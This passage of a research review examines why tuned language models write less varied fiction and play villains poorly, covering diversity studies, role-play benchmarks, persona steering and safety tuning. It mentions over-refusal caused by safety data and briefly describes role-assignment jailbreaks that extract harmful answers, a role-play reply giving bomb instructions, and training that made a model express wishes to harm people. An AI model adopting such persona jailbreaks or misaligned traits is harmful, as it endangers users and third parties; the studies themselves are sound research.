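Human judgements are available for a much shorter form. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had people compare four-line poems by three 70-billion-parameter models: the base version of Llama 3.1 and two models trained from it, Meta's Llama-Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI's Tulu 3.

The researchers took five random poems from each model on each of four subjects (coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones). People saw two poems at a time and chose the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred. Each question was a separate task so that one answer would not influence another. The researchers used 60 comparisons per contest to rank the 15 poems and declare a winner.

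| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 wins | 0 wins | 1 win |
| Llama-Instruct | 0 wins | 2 wins | 1 win |
| Tulu 3 | 0 wins | 2 wins | 2 wins |

A tuned model won three of the four contests for overall preference, but the base model won every contest for originality. One of the base model's coffee poems begins with adenosine, a chemical involved in sleepiness, and ends "wake up brain!" Tulu 3's begins "Rich aroma fills the air" and later calls coffee a soothing friend. Readers liked the base model's best work, but its poems had a median preference rank of only 10.5 out of 15.

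The judges' preferences correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Preference training on data from judges like these would push a model towards pleasant poems but not towards original ones. The judges did recognise originality when asked about it, but a developer who collects only overall preferences would not get that information.

These results are weak evidence for a claim about creativity in general. Each question had only four contests, and a model could win one with a single striking poem. The researchers also kept only poems of the right length, so the results don't show how often the base model failed to produce a usable one. And a four-line poem doesn't need much of what a story needs, such as consistent characters and a plot that makes sense.

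West and Potts also ran a simpler test, asking the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. Ideally, every number would come up equally often. The tuned models chose 7 far too often. The base models came much closer to an even spread, but 7 was their most common answer too. On this task, post-training seems to have exaggerated a preference that was already there.

### Favourites that base models already have

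West returned to that possibility in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026). The researchers took the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues had used to compare 25 models and collected 50 answers to each from OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models after every stage of post-training. The table shows the average similarity in meaning between a model's answers to the same request, where 1 is identical.

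| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before the models were trained on comparisons between answers. The requests that produced the most uniform answers at that point nearly always did so later too. Fortier and colleagues describe the later increases in similarity as modest.

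That description understates what DPO did. If we measure variety by subtracting each figure from 1, DPO removed about a third of the remaining variety in the Tulu models and 13% to 15% of it in the OLMo models. Li and colleagues also found that variety fell at DPO, by a large amount, when the same model continued the same opening five times. The loss in style was larger than the loss in meaning, perhaps because judges can reward a manner of writing whatever the request is about. Since Fortier and colleagues left base models out of this comparison, it can't show how much variety SFT removed.

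An early version of this dispute took place on the forum LessWrong. In November 2022, a user called janus published *Mysteries of Mode Collapse*, which described OpenAI's text-davinci-002 giving almost the same answer each time it was asked a question, and at first blamed RLHF. janus corrected the post because OpenAI had trained that model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), on human demonstrations and on model answers that human judges had rated highly. In March 2023, Arthur Conmy and Beren Millidge argued on the same forum that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, showed less of the problem. The correction ruled out RLHF as the cause in text-davinci-002, but it did not rule out human taste, because people had picked the answers that the model learned to imitate. Human judges can narrow a model's output through SFT as well as through preference training.

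To test whether SFT creates convergence or only brings it out, Fortier and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model to complete phrases like "time is a" with an image, but none was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, the five subjects in the test. The trained model still had clear favourites for most of these subjects. Time was a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. On average, the favourite appeared in 39% of samples.

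The researchers then repeated the training with one extra metaphor for each subject. When the extra metaphor used the model's existing favourite, the favourite's average share rose from 39% to 69%. In another version, the extra metaphors were about food, including one that described time as a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon, its bread already soft from the tomato. The model adopted none of the food images and still used its old favourites in 32% of samples.

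Fortier and colleagues' own follow-up contradicts their conclusion that SFT can't introduce convergence, only amplify it. Despite a strong preference for rivers, the model learned the sandwich once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. A developer's SFT data may contain millions of examples, many written by other models with their own habits, so an unusual name or image could easily appear more than seven times. It is unknown how many repetitions a model would need in a collection that large.

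The most direct evidence comes from base models, which have had no post-training. Given only "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama 3.1 8B produced metaphors ranging from a rubber band to a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." added before the same words, its metaphor was a river in 87% of samples. With the same greeting added, the base versions of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 produced a thief in 85% and 76% of samples. The effect was weaker for some subjects, and no single metaphor for hope appeared in more than 34% of samples.

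A prompt can make a model's answers converge without sounding like a chat assistant. When Fortier and colleagues gave Llama three well-known metaphors as examples, it answered with a river or a thief 99% of the time. After three less conventional ones, those two images made up only 29% of answers, and the rest included 26 different images. The cheerful opening may still work by telling the model to imitate an assistant. The web now contains a lot of text by assistants, and a base model trained on it may have learned their sameness. Fortier and colleagues suspect something like this with Qwen3, which needed less prompting to converge than the others.

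Base models seem to continue conventional writing with more conventional writing, and unusual writing with something less predictable. An assistant's polite opening is very conventional. This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion about openings such as "Sure". On this view, post-training makes a model respond to every request as if its reply had already begun with the polite opening. A writer can change what a base model predicts by changing the text it is given, but a tuned model starts by predicting what an assistant would write.

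But post-training can also change which answer a model favours. The base version of OLMo 3 7B preferred to call time a thief, but in the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its tuned versions, time is a river at every stage. They suggest that a base model holds several strong associations and that the training data influences which of them comes out. Their evidence comes almost entirely from metaphors, which have a few famous answers, and it is less clear what the famous answer to "Write a story" would be.

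### Elias, Mara and the lighthouse

Chat models do have a usual answer to that request. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They sent each model five short prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. Just over half the stories contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% contained someone called Elias. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

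The researchers used a language model to pick out the names, places and professions in each story, and found eleven words that were far more common than the rest. At least one of the eleven, which include Elara, baker and clockmaker, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The prompts gave the models no story details, which probably made the repetition worse, but Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts and in larger models from the same families.

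They then looked for the source of these words by counting them in 2,700 contemporary novels and in the public training data of OLMo 3, using a classifier to separate fiction from other text. The table shows how often some of the words occur per million words.

| Word | Novels | Fiction in OLMo 3's pre-training data | Fiction in its post-training data | Stories by the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
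| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 2,428 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 5,200 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 1,221 |
| baker | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 161 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 3,005 |

The name Elara is about 90 times as common in OLMo 3's post-training fiction as in the fiction used earlier in training, and 11 times as common again in the models' own stories. Its popularity plainly doesn't come from novels. Post-training data could have introduced the name, and training could then have amplified it. That explanation works less well for lighthouses, which are only about twice as common in the post-training fiction as in the earlier fiction, but roughly 300 times as common again in the models' stories.

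In their abstract, Hamilton and Mimno point to preference data as the source of the recurring elements, and Li and colleagues cite the study for this claim. The detailed results are less clear. At least one of the core words appears in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. The words are more concentrated in the later stages, but the SFT data contains many more stories, so 2,092 of its stories include at least one of these words, compared with 548 for DPO and 370 for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data can't explain the words' dominance, since fewer than 4% of all the post-training stories contain any of them.

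The DPO figure is also based only on words in the chosen answer of each pair, but DPO learns from the rejected answers too. If the name Elias appears equally often in the rejected answers, the pairs don't specifically train the model to favor it. To show that preference data was responsible, someone would have to compare the chosen and rejected answers, or retrain the model without the lighthouse stories and check whether it still writes about the keeper.

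Still, a word can be rare in the data and dominate the output. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model asked for a story would choose a lighthouse 1% of the time and each of 990 other settings 0.1% of the time. If training then cubed these probabilities and rescaled them, as in the earlier example of three continuations, the lighthouse would appear in about half of all stories. A small lead is enough because no other setting is common enough to compete. This doesn't explain why the lighthouse had the lead. Lighthouses are rare in the fiction OLMo 3 learned from, and Fortier and colleagues found, in a preliminary analysis, that an image's frequency in pre-training text did not predict whether a model would settle on it.

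Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about characters from games and cartoons, and others contain crude humour or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that models learn in training to avoid both kinds, and so copy the few stories that are harmless and original. They did not test this idea. If it is right, safety tuning is partly responsible for Elias.

The two studies of where sameness comes from are therefore compatible on most points. A base model may already favor the river metaphor, which is old and familiar, while post-training data introduces the name Elara, which has no such history. In both cases, later training turns a modest preference into a strong one. How often new habits come from the data developers add remains in dispute, because Fortier and colleagues planted their metaphors in a very small collection, and Hamilton and Mimno did no training.

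### Counting only the good answers

All these comparisons treat variety as valuable whatever its quality. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that doesn't, called effective semantic diversity. An answer counts only if it is good enough for the task and differs in meaning from the other answers that count:

effective semantic diversity = number of distinct valid answers / number of answers generated

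Suppose we score models by the share of their stories that are both coherent and distinct. A base model writes ten different stories, but seven fall apart halfway through, so it scores 0.3. A tuned model writes ten coherent stories that use only four distinct ideas, so it scores 0.4, even though its writing is far more repetitive. Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models can beat both base and SFT models when quality counts in this way.

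This finding is consistent with the evidence of narrowing, because a model can lose variety overall and still produce more good, distinct answers. In Wang and colleagues' test, the base version of Llama 3 8B gave about three times as many distinct answers as the assistant version. If all the assistant's distinct answers were usable, the base model would have fewer usable answers if less than about a third of its distinct answers were usable. Its low quality score makes that quite possible.

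The score depends on how strictly someone judges whether a story holds together. If five of the ten base-model stories in the example held together instead of three, the base model would win by 0.5 to 0.4. The better choice also depends on how many drafts a writer is willing to read. The tuned model is better for someone who wants one usable scene right away, but it may not be for someone who will throw away nine drafts to find a surprising tenth, since a repetitive model soon runs out of new ideas. Vauhini Vara worked roughly like the more patient writer when she discarded GPT-3's early attempts at her essay.

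Deciding which answers are valid is harder for a story than for a request with fixed requirements. A strange but readable story would pass a test that only rejects incoherent text, but it might fail one based on the preferences of ordinary judges. That second test would then count the tuned model's pleasant stories and exclude the originality that writers miss. In West and Potts's contests, the base model's poems mostly ranked low on preference, but one of them was the most original in every contest.

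## Playing villains and building on a partner's idea

Most of the experiments so far had a model write alone from a single request, but a shared scene requires more. If the user plays the baker and asks the assistant to play her dead husband's creditor, the assistant has to stop sounding helpful and speak as a man who wants money from a widow. He should still be greedy and suspicious twenty turns later. The assistant also has to accept whatever the user invents about the debt or the bread, and add developments of its own. Researchers have studied in some detail how well models play a character, but they have barely measured how much models contribute to a scene.

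### How well models play villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models play bad characters as convincingly as good ones. They used 800 characters from 325 scenes in fiction, split equally across four moral levels. Moral paragons include Jean Valjean from *Les Misérables*. Flawed but good characters mean well but may use questionable methods. Egoists put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm. Villains, such as the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt people.

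Each model received a character's profile and a scene, with an instruction to perform as an expert actor. Another language model then looked for words, actions or thoughts that didn't fit the profile and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The character's score was

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

*D* is the sum of the ratings, *D*ₘ is the most severe one and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater risk of a lapse in a longer dialogue.

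In one scene, Maeve, an ancient queen and expert manipulator, tries to talk her way into the tower of a paranoid king called Erawan. The judge took 5 points from Claude Opus 4.1's Maeve for giving away vital information too easily and 3 for snarling and raging. If she spoke six times (an assumed figure), her score would be 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, lost only 4 points on the same character, for a reckless provocation, and would score 3.5 at the same length.

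The table shows the average for all the models tested and the results for six of them with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

| Model | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models tested | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.42 | 3.27 | 2.97 | 2.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.37 | 3.12 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.35 | 3.23 | 2.83 | 2.54 |
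| Grok 4 Fast | 3.25 | 3.09 | 2.67 | 2.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.20 | 3.02 | 2.54 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.33 |

The average falls by 0.43 between flawed but good characters and egoists, and by only 0.09 between egoists and villains. The models' main difficulty therefore starts with selfish characters, not only with those who murder or torture. The baker's creditor would probably count as an egoist, since he only wants his money back.

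Yi and colleagues also say that models commonly replace subtle malice with open aggression. In the original story, Maeve changes shape and tries to seduce Erawan, who turns her down. In Claude's version, she calls him an "arrogant fool" and he threatens to send her back "in pieces". GLM-4.6 instead had them exchange calculated smiles and probe each other for weaknesses. The researchers print only this scene and don't count how often the problem occurred. The open aggression is nearly the opposite of the muted conflict OLMo wrote when it continued magazine stories, perhaps because these models were given a profile that described the character as cruel.

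### Is safety tuning responsible?

Yi and colleagues attribute the weak villains to safety tuning, but they compared finished models and did not test any model before and after that tuning. They infer the cause from which character traits and which models scored badly.

Negative traits drew an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, the hypocritical, deceitful and selfish drew especially high penalties of about 3.5. That makes sense if training a model to be honest and helpful makes it worse at playing liars. However, loyal characters drew a higher penalty than manipulative, cruel or selfish ones at every moral level where both appeared. Loyal villains averaged 3.74, though there were only 23 of them. The 110 loyal paragons averaged 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists. No safety policy discourages loyalty, so loyalty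 and deceit may both be hard to play because they depend on a character's relationships and history, whereas a model can show anger in a single line.

The comparison between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked second in general chat on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, but 16th out of 18 for villains. Yi and colleagues take this as a sign that strong safety tuning gets in the way. Yet the two models below it were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which they don't single out as especially cautious. Claude models also score a little below some others on heroes, so the drop in score from paragons to villains is a fairer test. Among the seven models that the researchers ran both with and without reasoning, the average drop was 0.72 points for the two Claude models and 0.62 for the other five. Grok 4 Fast with reasoning and Claude Opus 4.1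 without it both dropped by 0.75.

The judge's reliability is also uncertain, because the researchers report no human check of its ratings and no scores for the novelists' own dialogue. If the judge would mark down even a well-written villain more than a well-written hero, some of the decline comes from the scoring. The researchers did rule out two simpler explanations. Changing whether the prompt said "you are" or "you are playing" the character made little difference, and reasoning before the reply slightly lowered the average villain score, from 2.59 to 2.57.

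Even if training is the cause, the large drop when models play egoists suggests that harm avoidance is only part of it, because a selfish character doesn't have to do anything dangerous. Training a model to be agreeable and put the user's needs first could make selfish characters hard to play, even if the training included no examples of harmful requests.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, came closer to showing a cause because they changed one model's training data. They trained Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogue, varying the villains' share from 0% to 50%. As that share grew, the model got better at reproducing its characters' knowledge and style, and the negative social behaviour expected of villains, but did worse on multiple-choice safety questions about offensive language and bias.

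This is good evidence that teaching a small model to play villains can weaken its safety training. It doesn't establish that safety training makes a model worse at playing them. A multiple-choice test also can't measure how much more harmful the model's own writing became.

Tang and colleagues also claim to have found a trade-off across nine older models, including Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, but their calculation guarantees one. They converted each model's normalised safety score *Ŝ* and role-play score *Û* into shares:

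*P*_safety = e^*Ŝ* / (e^*Ŝ* + e^*Û*)

*P*_role-play = e^*Û* / (e^*Ŝ* + e^*Û*)

The two shares add up to 1, so one falls whenever the other rises. A model that improved equally on both tests would keep the same shares.

Their example of a role-playing game with the Joker suggests that the conflict is often avoidable. In one reply, the Joker gives detailed instructions for making a bomb, while in another he expresses his philosophy and motives. Most scenes would lose little by leaving out the instructions.

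Tang and colleagues built a training method on this idea. They judge risk by the character and the question together, so asking the Joker about explosives is riskier than asking him about his childhood. GPT-4 wrote a library of typical exchanges for each villain, and the more closely a new question resembled them, the more weight the researchers gave to safety. Before each reply, the model set target scores for safety and role-play, then wrote a reply to match. The researchers also generated 20 replies for each of 4,886 risky examples and trained the model further on the replies that passed a safety threshold. They report safer replies with very little loss in role-play quality. With this method, a villain could be vicious in an argument and careful only when the user asked about bombs.

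### How the assistant can show through a character

The assistant's own manner may affect every character it plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a view of chat assistants that they and others at Anthropic have found useful. A base model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what someone in a story will do next requires some model of that person's aims and beliefs, and post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, a request for a villain goes to a model that has practised one polite character far more than any other.

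One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that isn't supposed to be in its voice. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which the user offered it two tasks, to be chosen by a coin flip. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a program to work out how best to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Claude continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

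Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. One, which they call "persona leakage", is that the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes, possibly including other characters' speech. Another is that the model may have learned to predict situations that turn out as the Assistant would like. Either could spoil a story. Under the first, the creditor might become oddly considerate; under the second, he might stay greedy but someone would turn up to pay the debt. They didn't test fiction, though, and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

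The same account suggests how a developer might train better villains. Marks and colleagues compare training to raising a child, who learns to bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play. Similarly, training a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can make it say in unrelated conversations that it wants to harm people. This effect disappears if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. A developer might therefore be able to reward convincing cruelty in clearly labelled fiction without making the assistant cruel. The results from Llama 3 8B are a reason for caution, because its safety scores fell even though its villain dialogue also came from named characters.

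### Measuring distance from the default character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant in the internal numbers of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions under each instruction, which made 1,200 answers per role. They averaged a model's internal numbers over the answers in which it took on the role, giving one long list per role, and did the same for its ordinary behaviour.

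The Assistant Axis is the main direction separating the Assistant from other characters, found by subtracting the average for fully played roles from the average for the default Assistant. Consultants, evaluators and reviewers lie towards the Assistant's end. Bards, ghosts and tricksters lie towards the other end, as do traits such as "dramatic", "enigmatic" and "subversive". The poet, the pirate and the comedian were among the roles least like Qwen's default. Many of the characters in an ordinary adventure story are therefore very different from these models' default persona.

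The researchers changed a model's position on the axis while it was writing. In one test, they told Qwen it was a debugger and asked its name. Without any adjustment, it answered that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they pushed it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience. When they pushed it further, it called itself C-17 and said it prayed to the god of the code. At the extreme, Llama and Gemma also slipped into mystical, poetic prose. A model can thus leave the assistant persona without playing the intended character any better.

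Some of the Assistant's mildness seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the matching base models towards the Assistant. Given openings such as "My job is to", the steered models described the work of therapists and consultants more often. Llama also described itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded, and Gemma less often as energetic or enthusiastic. These are only self-descriptions from two models, but they suggest that base models already associate helpful professionals with some blandness. A developer who chose such a character might therefore get some of that blandness even without training on safety examples.

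A model's position also changes during a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models helping with writing stayed close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and discussions of AI consciousness moved them away. Requests for a particular voice, such as "rougher, more ironic", also moved them away, while editing requests kept them close. The latest message predicted the model's position well, but it hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

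This could make a character hard to sustain when the user alternates between playing a scene and discussing it. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a broker of illegal share tips. Questions about the broker's past moved Qwen away from the Assistant, but requests for explanations and practical advice gradually brought it back. By then it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated attempts, though earlier it had consistently given unethical information. A writer who pauses a scene to ask for a plot summary might return to a more cautious character, but one conversation can't show how common this is.

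### Keeping a model close to the Assistant

Developers have a good reason to limit how far a model moves from its default. Lu and colleagues tested prompts that assign the model a role, such as a violent extremist, to obtain harmful answers. These prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without a role produced harmful answers at most 4.5% of the time.

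The researchers' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the list of internal numbers at one layer of the model, *v* is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 4. If the model's position is 1, the min term in the formula is −3, and subtracting −3 times *v* raises the position to 4. If the position is 6, the min term is 0 and nothing changes. The method works only when applied to several layers at once.

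With the best settings, capping cut harmful answers to the role-based prompts by nearly 60% without lowering overall results on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of these tests measures role-play or fiction, so it is unknown whether capping makes a model less useful to fiction writers. The insider-trading conversation hints that it could. With capping, Qwen still accepted the part of the broker, but it either refused the user's requests or suggested ethical alternatives. That is the right response to someone who wants to trade illegally, but it would make the broker unconvincing as a criminal in a crime story.

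Distance from the Assistant is also a crude measure of danger. In Qwen, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. A limit on that distance would restrain both roles. Lu and colleagues describe using such methods in products as an open challenge, so their work doesn't explain why today's assistants play villains as they do. The three models they tested were also much less capable than frontier models and ran without reasoning.

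### Working with people

Users can judge a partner's contribution in ways that a benchmark of finished replies can't. The comedians in the 2023 Google DeepMind workshops wanted a partner that would take risks. One said the assistant's comedy stayed "straight-laced" however much they prompted it, and another said it had no perspective and so couldn't take risks. A third said moderation disrupts the writing process because comedians often begin with weak or offensive material and improve it later, but the assistant started cleaning up before there was anything to explore.

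Mirowski and colleagues found that improvisers, actors, directors and dancers rated the assistants higher than full-time stand-up comedians did. Improvisers may be better at using a poor suggestion because they practise accepting whatever a partner gives them, but with just twenty participants, this is only a possibility. The average rating was 50 out of 100 in August 2023 and 60 in the later workshops, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

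Theatre companies have long put that skill to use. *The Theater Stage as Laboratory* (2025) describes *Yes, Android*, a 2017 Toronto show in which actors read lines written by a language model, and a 2021 project in which the company Improbotics used an AI narrator for long scenes. In such shows, the cast can make sense of a strange line, so the model is useful even if all it does is surprise them. When a writer works alone with a chat assistant, the writer often supplies the surprises and the assistant makes them coherent.

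*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) is a rare comparison of a base and a tuned model as writing partners. The researchers hired 38 writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics. The writers worked alone on a third of the essays, with the base version of GPT-3 on another third, and with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 on the rest. With either model, they could press a key to see five possible continuations and accept, edit or ignore them.

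| | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | – | 71.3% | 70.5% |
| Text written by the model | – | 35.6% | 32.5% |
| Similarity between essays on one topic (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Main points that were distinct | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

Only the tuned model made the essays significantly more alike. The similarity score rose by just 0.012, but the drop in distinct points was clearer. The share of distinct points depends on how strictly the researchers grouped similar ones, though essays written with the tuned model had the lowest share at every setting they tried. The writers' own sentences stayed as varied as before, so the sameness came from the model's text.

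The writers accepted the base model's suggestions just as often as the tuned model's. Base models score badly when they write a whole answer, but here a person could choose from five short continuations and keep control of the essay. An erratic model may be more useful this way. But the experiment didn't involve stories, and Padmakumar and He compared two finished systems, so their results can't separate the effect of safety tuning from that of the rest of post-training.

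### Who introduces the new ideas?

An assistant can contribute a third of the words and still leave the important decisions to the writer. In interviews for *NarrativeLoom* (2026), one writer wanted a partner that could offer "different possibilities", and another complained of prompting repeatedly for half an hour without making progress. A third said that AI systems struggled to stay consistent over a long work. These problems might not show up in any single reply.

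Two recent studies examine turn-taking directly. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) collected 91 stories in which a person and one of four language models took ten turns each, writing about 25 to 30 words at a time. Both received the same instruction, which described them as co-authors. The short turns let researchers trace how each contribution responds to the previous one, but they leave little room for a model to develop an idea. The person also always wrote first, so the model never had to start a story.

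*Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate* (2026) finds that when people and models write stories together, the models elaborate on what the people introduce. It compares these stories with ones written by pairs of people and by two copies of the same model. The human pairs are an important control because someone has to write first in those too, and one partner might take the lead in any collaboration. All the partners had identical instructions, so nobody told the model to take a supporting role.

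Elaborating on a partner's idea isn't always passive. If the user invents the creditor, and the model accepts him and reveals that he has already eaten three loaves, the model has made a proper contribution by Cho and May's definition of "yes, and". Describing his coat for 30 words gives the user little to respond to. A measure of initiative would have to distinguish these cases, perhaps by counting the facts each partner adds that the other later uses.

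Researchers have hardly measured this kind of initiative. The villain benchmark penalises a character for departing from its profile but gives no credit for changing the direction of a scene, and the formula's bonus for extra turns applies even if nothing happens in them. The co-writing studies compare people with models, which can show that models take less initiative but not which part of their training is responsible. To find that out, researchers would have to pair the same people with a base model and its successive tuned versions, including one trained without safety examples.

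## How much of the flatness comes from safety tuning

To find out whether safety tuning makes a model's fiction flat, researchers would need to train two copies of the same base model, one with safety examples and one with ordinary examples in their place. They would keep the rest of the training the same and then compare the stories each copy writes. A few experiments come close to this design, but none measured creative writing.

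With such a pair, the researchers could estimate how much of the loss is due to safety tuning. If *V* is a measure of variety, such as the number of distinct plots in ten drafts, then

share due to safety tuning = (*V*_without − *V*_with) / (*V*_base − *V*_with)

If the base model produces eight distinct plots, the copy trained without safety examples produces four, and the copy trained with them produces three, then post-training removed five plots and the safety examples account for one of those, or 20%. That figure would hold only for one training recipe, because safety examples might remove more or fewer plots when mixed with different data. The share could also be much larger for other features, such as conflict between characters, than for plots.

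### Experiments that come close

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI compared models trained on helpfulness data with and without added human safety judgements. Adding the judgements clearly caused over-refusal, but the researchers didn't examine whether it made stories duller.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that were more closely matched, but both were safety-tuned, so the results can't show how a model would write without safety tuning.

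Ai2 has already released a model that could be used for the missing test. *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT-no-safety-data* is a version of Tulu 3 that, as its name indicates, went through SFT without the safety data. Fortier and colleagues measured how similar the ordinary Tulu 3 8B's answers were after SFT, so anyone could give the same requests to the version without safety data and compare the two figures. But that comparison would cover only SFT, and the ordinary model's answers became more alike after DPO. To learn what safety data contributes at that stage, someone would have to continue training both versions, with and without the safety comparisons.

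Researchers could use the Allen Institute's later OLMo 3 models in the same way, because their training data is public. CoCoNot, the safety collection listed in *Alignment Pretraining*, makes up about 0.5% of the SFT examples and 1.5% of the preference pairs, though it isn't the only safety data. A small share of the data can still have a large effect, as Mu and colleagues' first attempt with human safety judgements showed.

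Removing everything labelled as safety data might not remove all the caution either. The same list includes 302,406 SFT examples from WildChat, nearly 28 times as many as from CoCoNot. WildChat is a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and if some of ChatGPT's answers are cautious, a model trained on them can learn that caution. The comparison would then understate the effect of safety tuning, because the copy trained without safety data would still have learned some caution from ChatGPT.

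### When caution and sameness appear

The order in which OLMo models change during training gives some indirect evidence. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 chat model and the version trained to reason step by step. The chat model learned most of its caution during SFT, and the reasoning version's rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench fell to 8.9% after SFT. DPO then made both models less safe.

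The larger OLMo model that Li and colleagues tested lost most of its variety in style during DPO, when it became slightly less cautious. If caution were the main cause of sameness, we would expect the largest loss of variety when the model became more cautious.

The timing fits safety tuning better for conflict, which fell sharply during SFT, when OLMo models also learn to refuse. Safety examples could have taught the model to avoid quarrels, but so could the many other examples in which a polite assistant answers questions.

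This argument compares models of different sizes. It also relies on the unsafe-answer rate, which measures how a model behaves rather than how much safety training it has just had, so the safety pairs used in DPO could have changed the model's style without making it safer. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* gives the argument a little support from a commercial model. The team traced most of Gemini's safety-related properties to pre-training and SFT combined, rather than to later stages such as reinforcement learning, but they warn against assuming the same of other model families.

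### The study that blamed debiasing

Writers who blame safety tuning can cite *Creativity Has Left the Chat: The Price of Debiasing Language Models* (Mohammadi, 2024), which compares base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 in three experiments.

In one of Mohammadi's experiments, the models invented customers, each with a name, age, nationality and personality type, who reviewed a coffee machine linked to a smartwatch. The chat model repeatedly used a few names, such as Emily and Samantha, while the base model used many more. In another, each model repeatedly continued a text about the computing pioneer Grace Hopper that began "Grace Hopper was". The chat model's continuations fell into a few clusters by meaning, while the base model's were more spread out. When Mohammadi steered the chat model away from its usual answers partway through, it returned to one of them.

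In the remaining experiment, the models continued a sentence about Steve, the head of a startup. Mohammadi took the five most likely tokens at each step and calculated their entropy, which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The base model's average entropy was significantly higher. The measure excludes every token below fifth place, so it probably misses some of the base model's variety.

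These results are good evidence that the chat model was less varied, but they don't show that debiasing was responsible. Mohammadi describes RLHF as a process for reducing bias and toxicity, but developers also use it to make models helpful, clear and pleasant to talk to. Llama 2's chat version had gone through all of this training, as well as SFT. Safety tuning is one of several differences between the two models, and the experiments can't isolate its effect.

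In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, RLHF made summaries more alike even though it wasn't aimed at safety. Mohammadi also defines creativity as variety, so the study doesn't show whether the customers the base model invented were any more interesting.

The study remains useful as an early description of the problem, and its advice is relevant to writers. Mohammadi recommends learning to prompt base models where variety matters most, while acknowledging that they don't work as chatbots without further training. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was unusually cautious, so the difference may not be the same size in current assistants.

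### Preference training and commercial pressure

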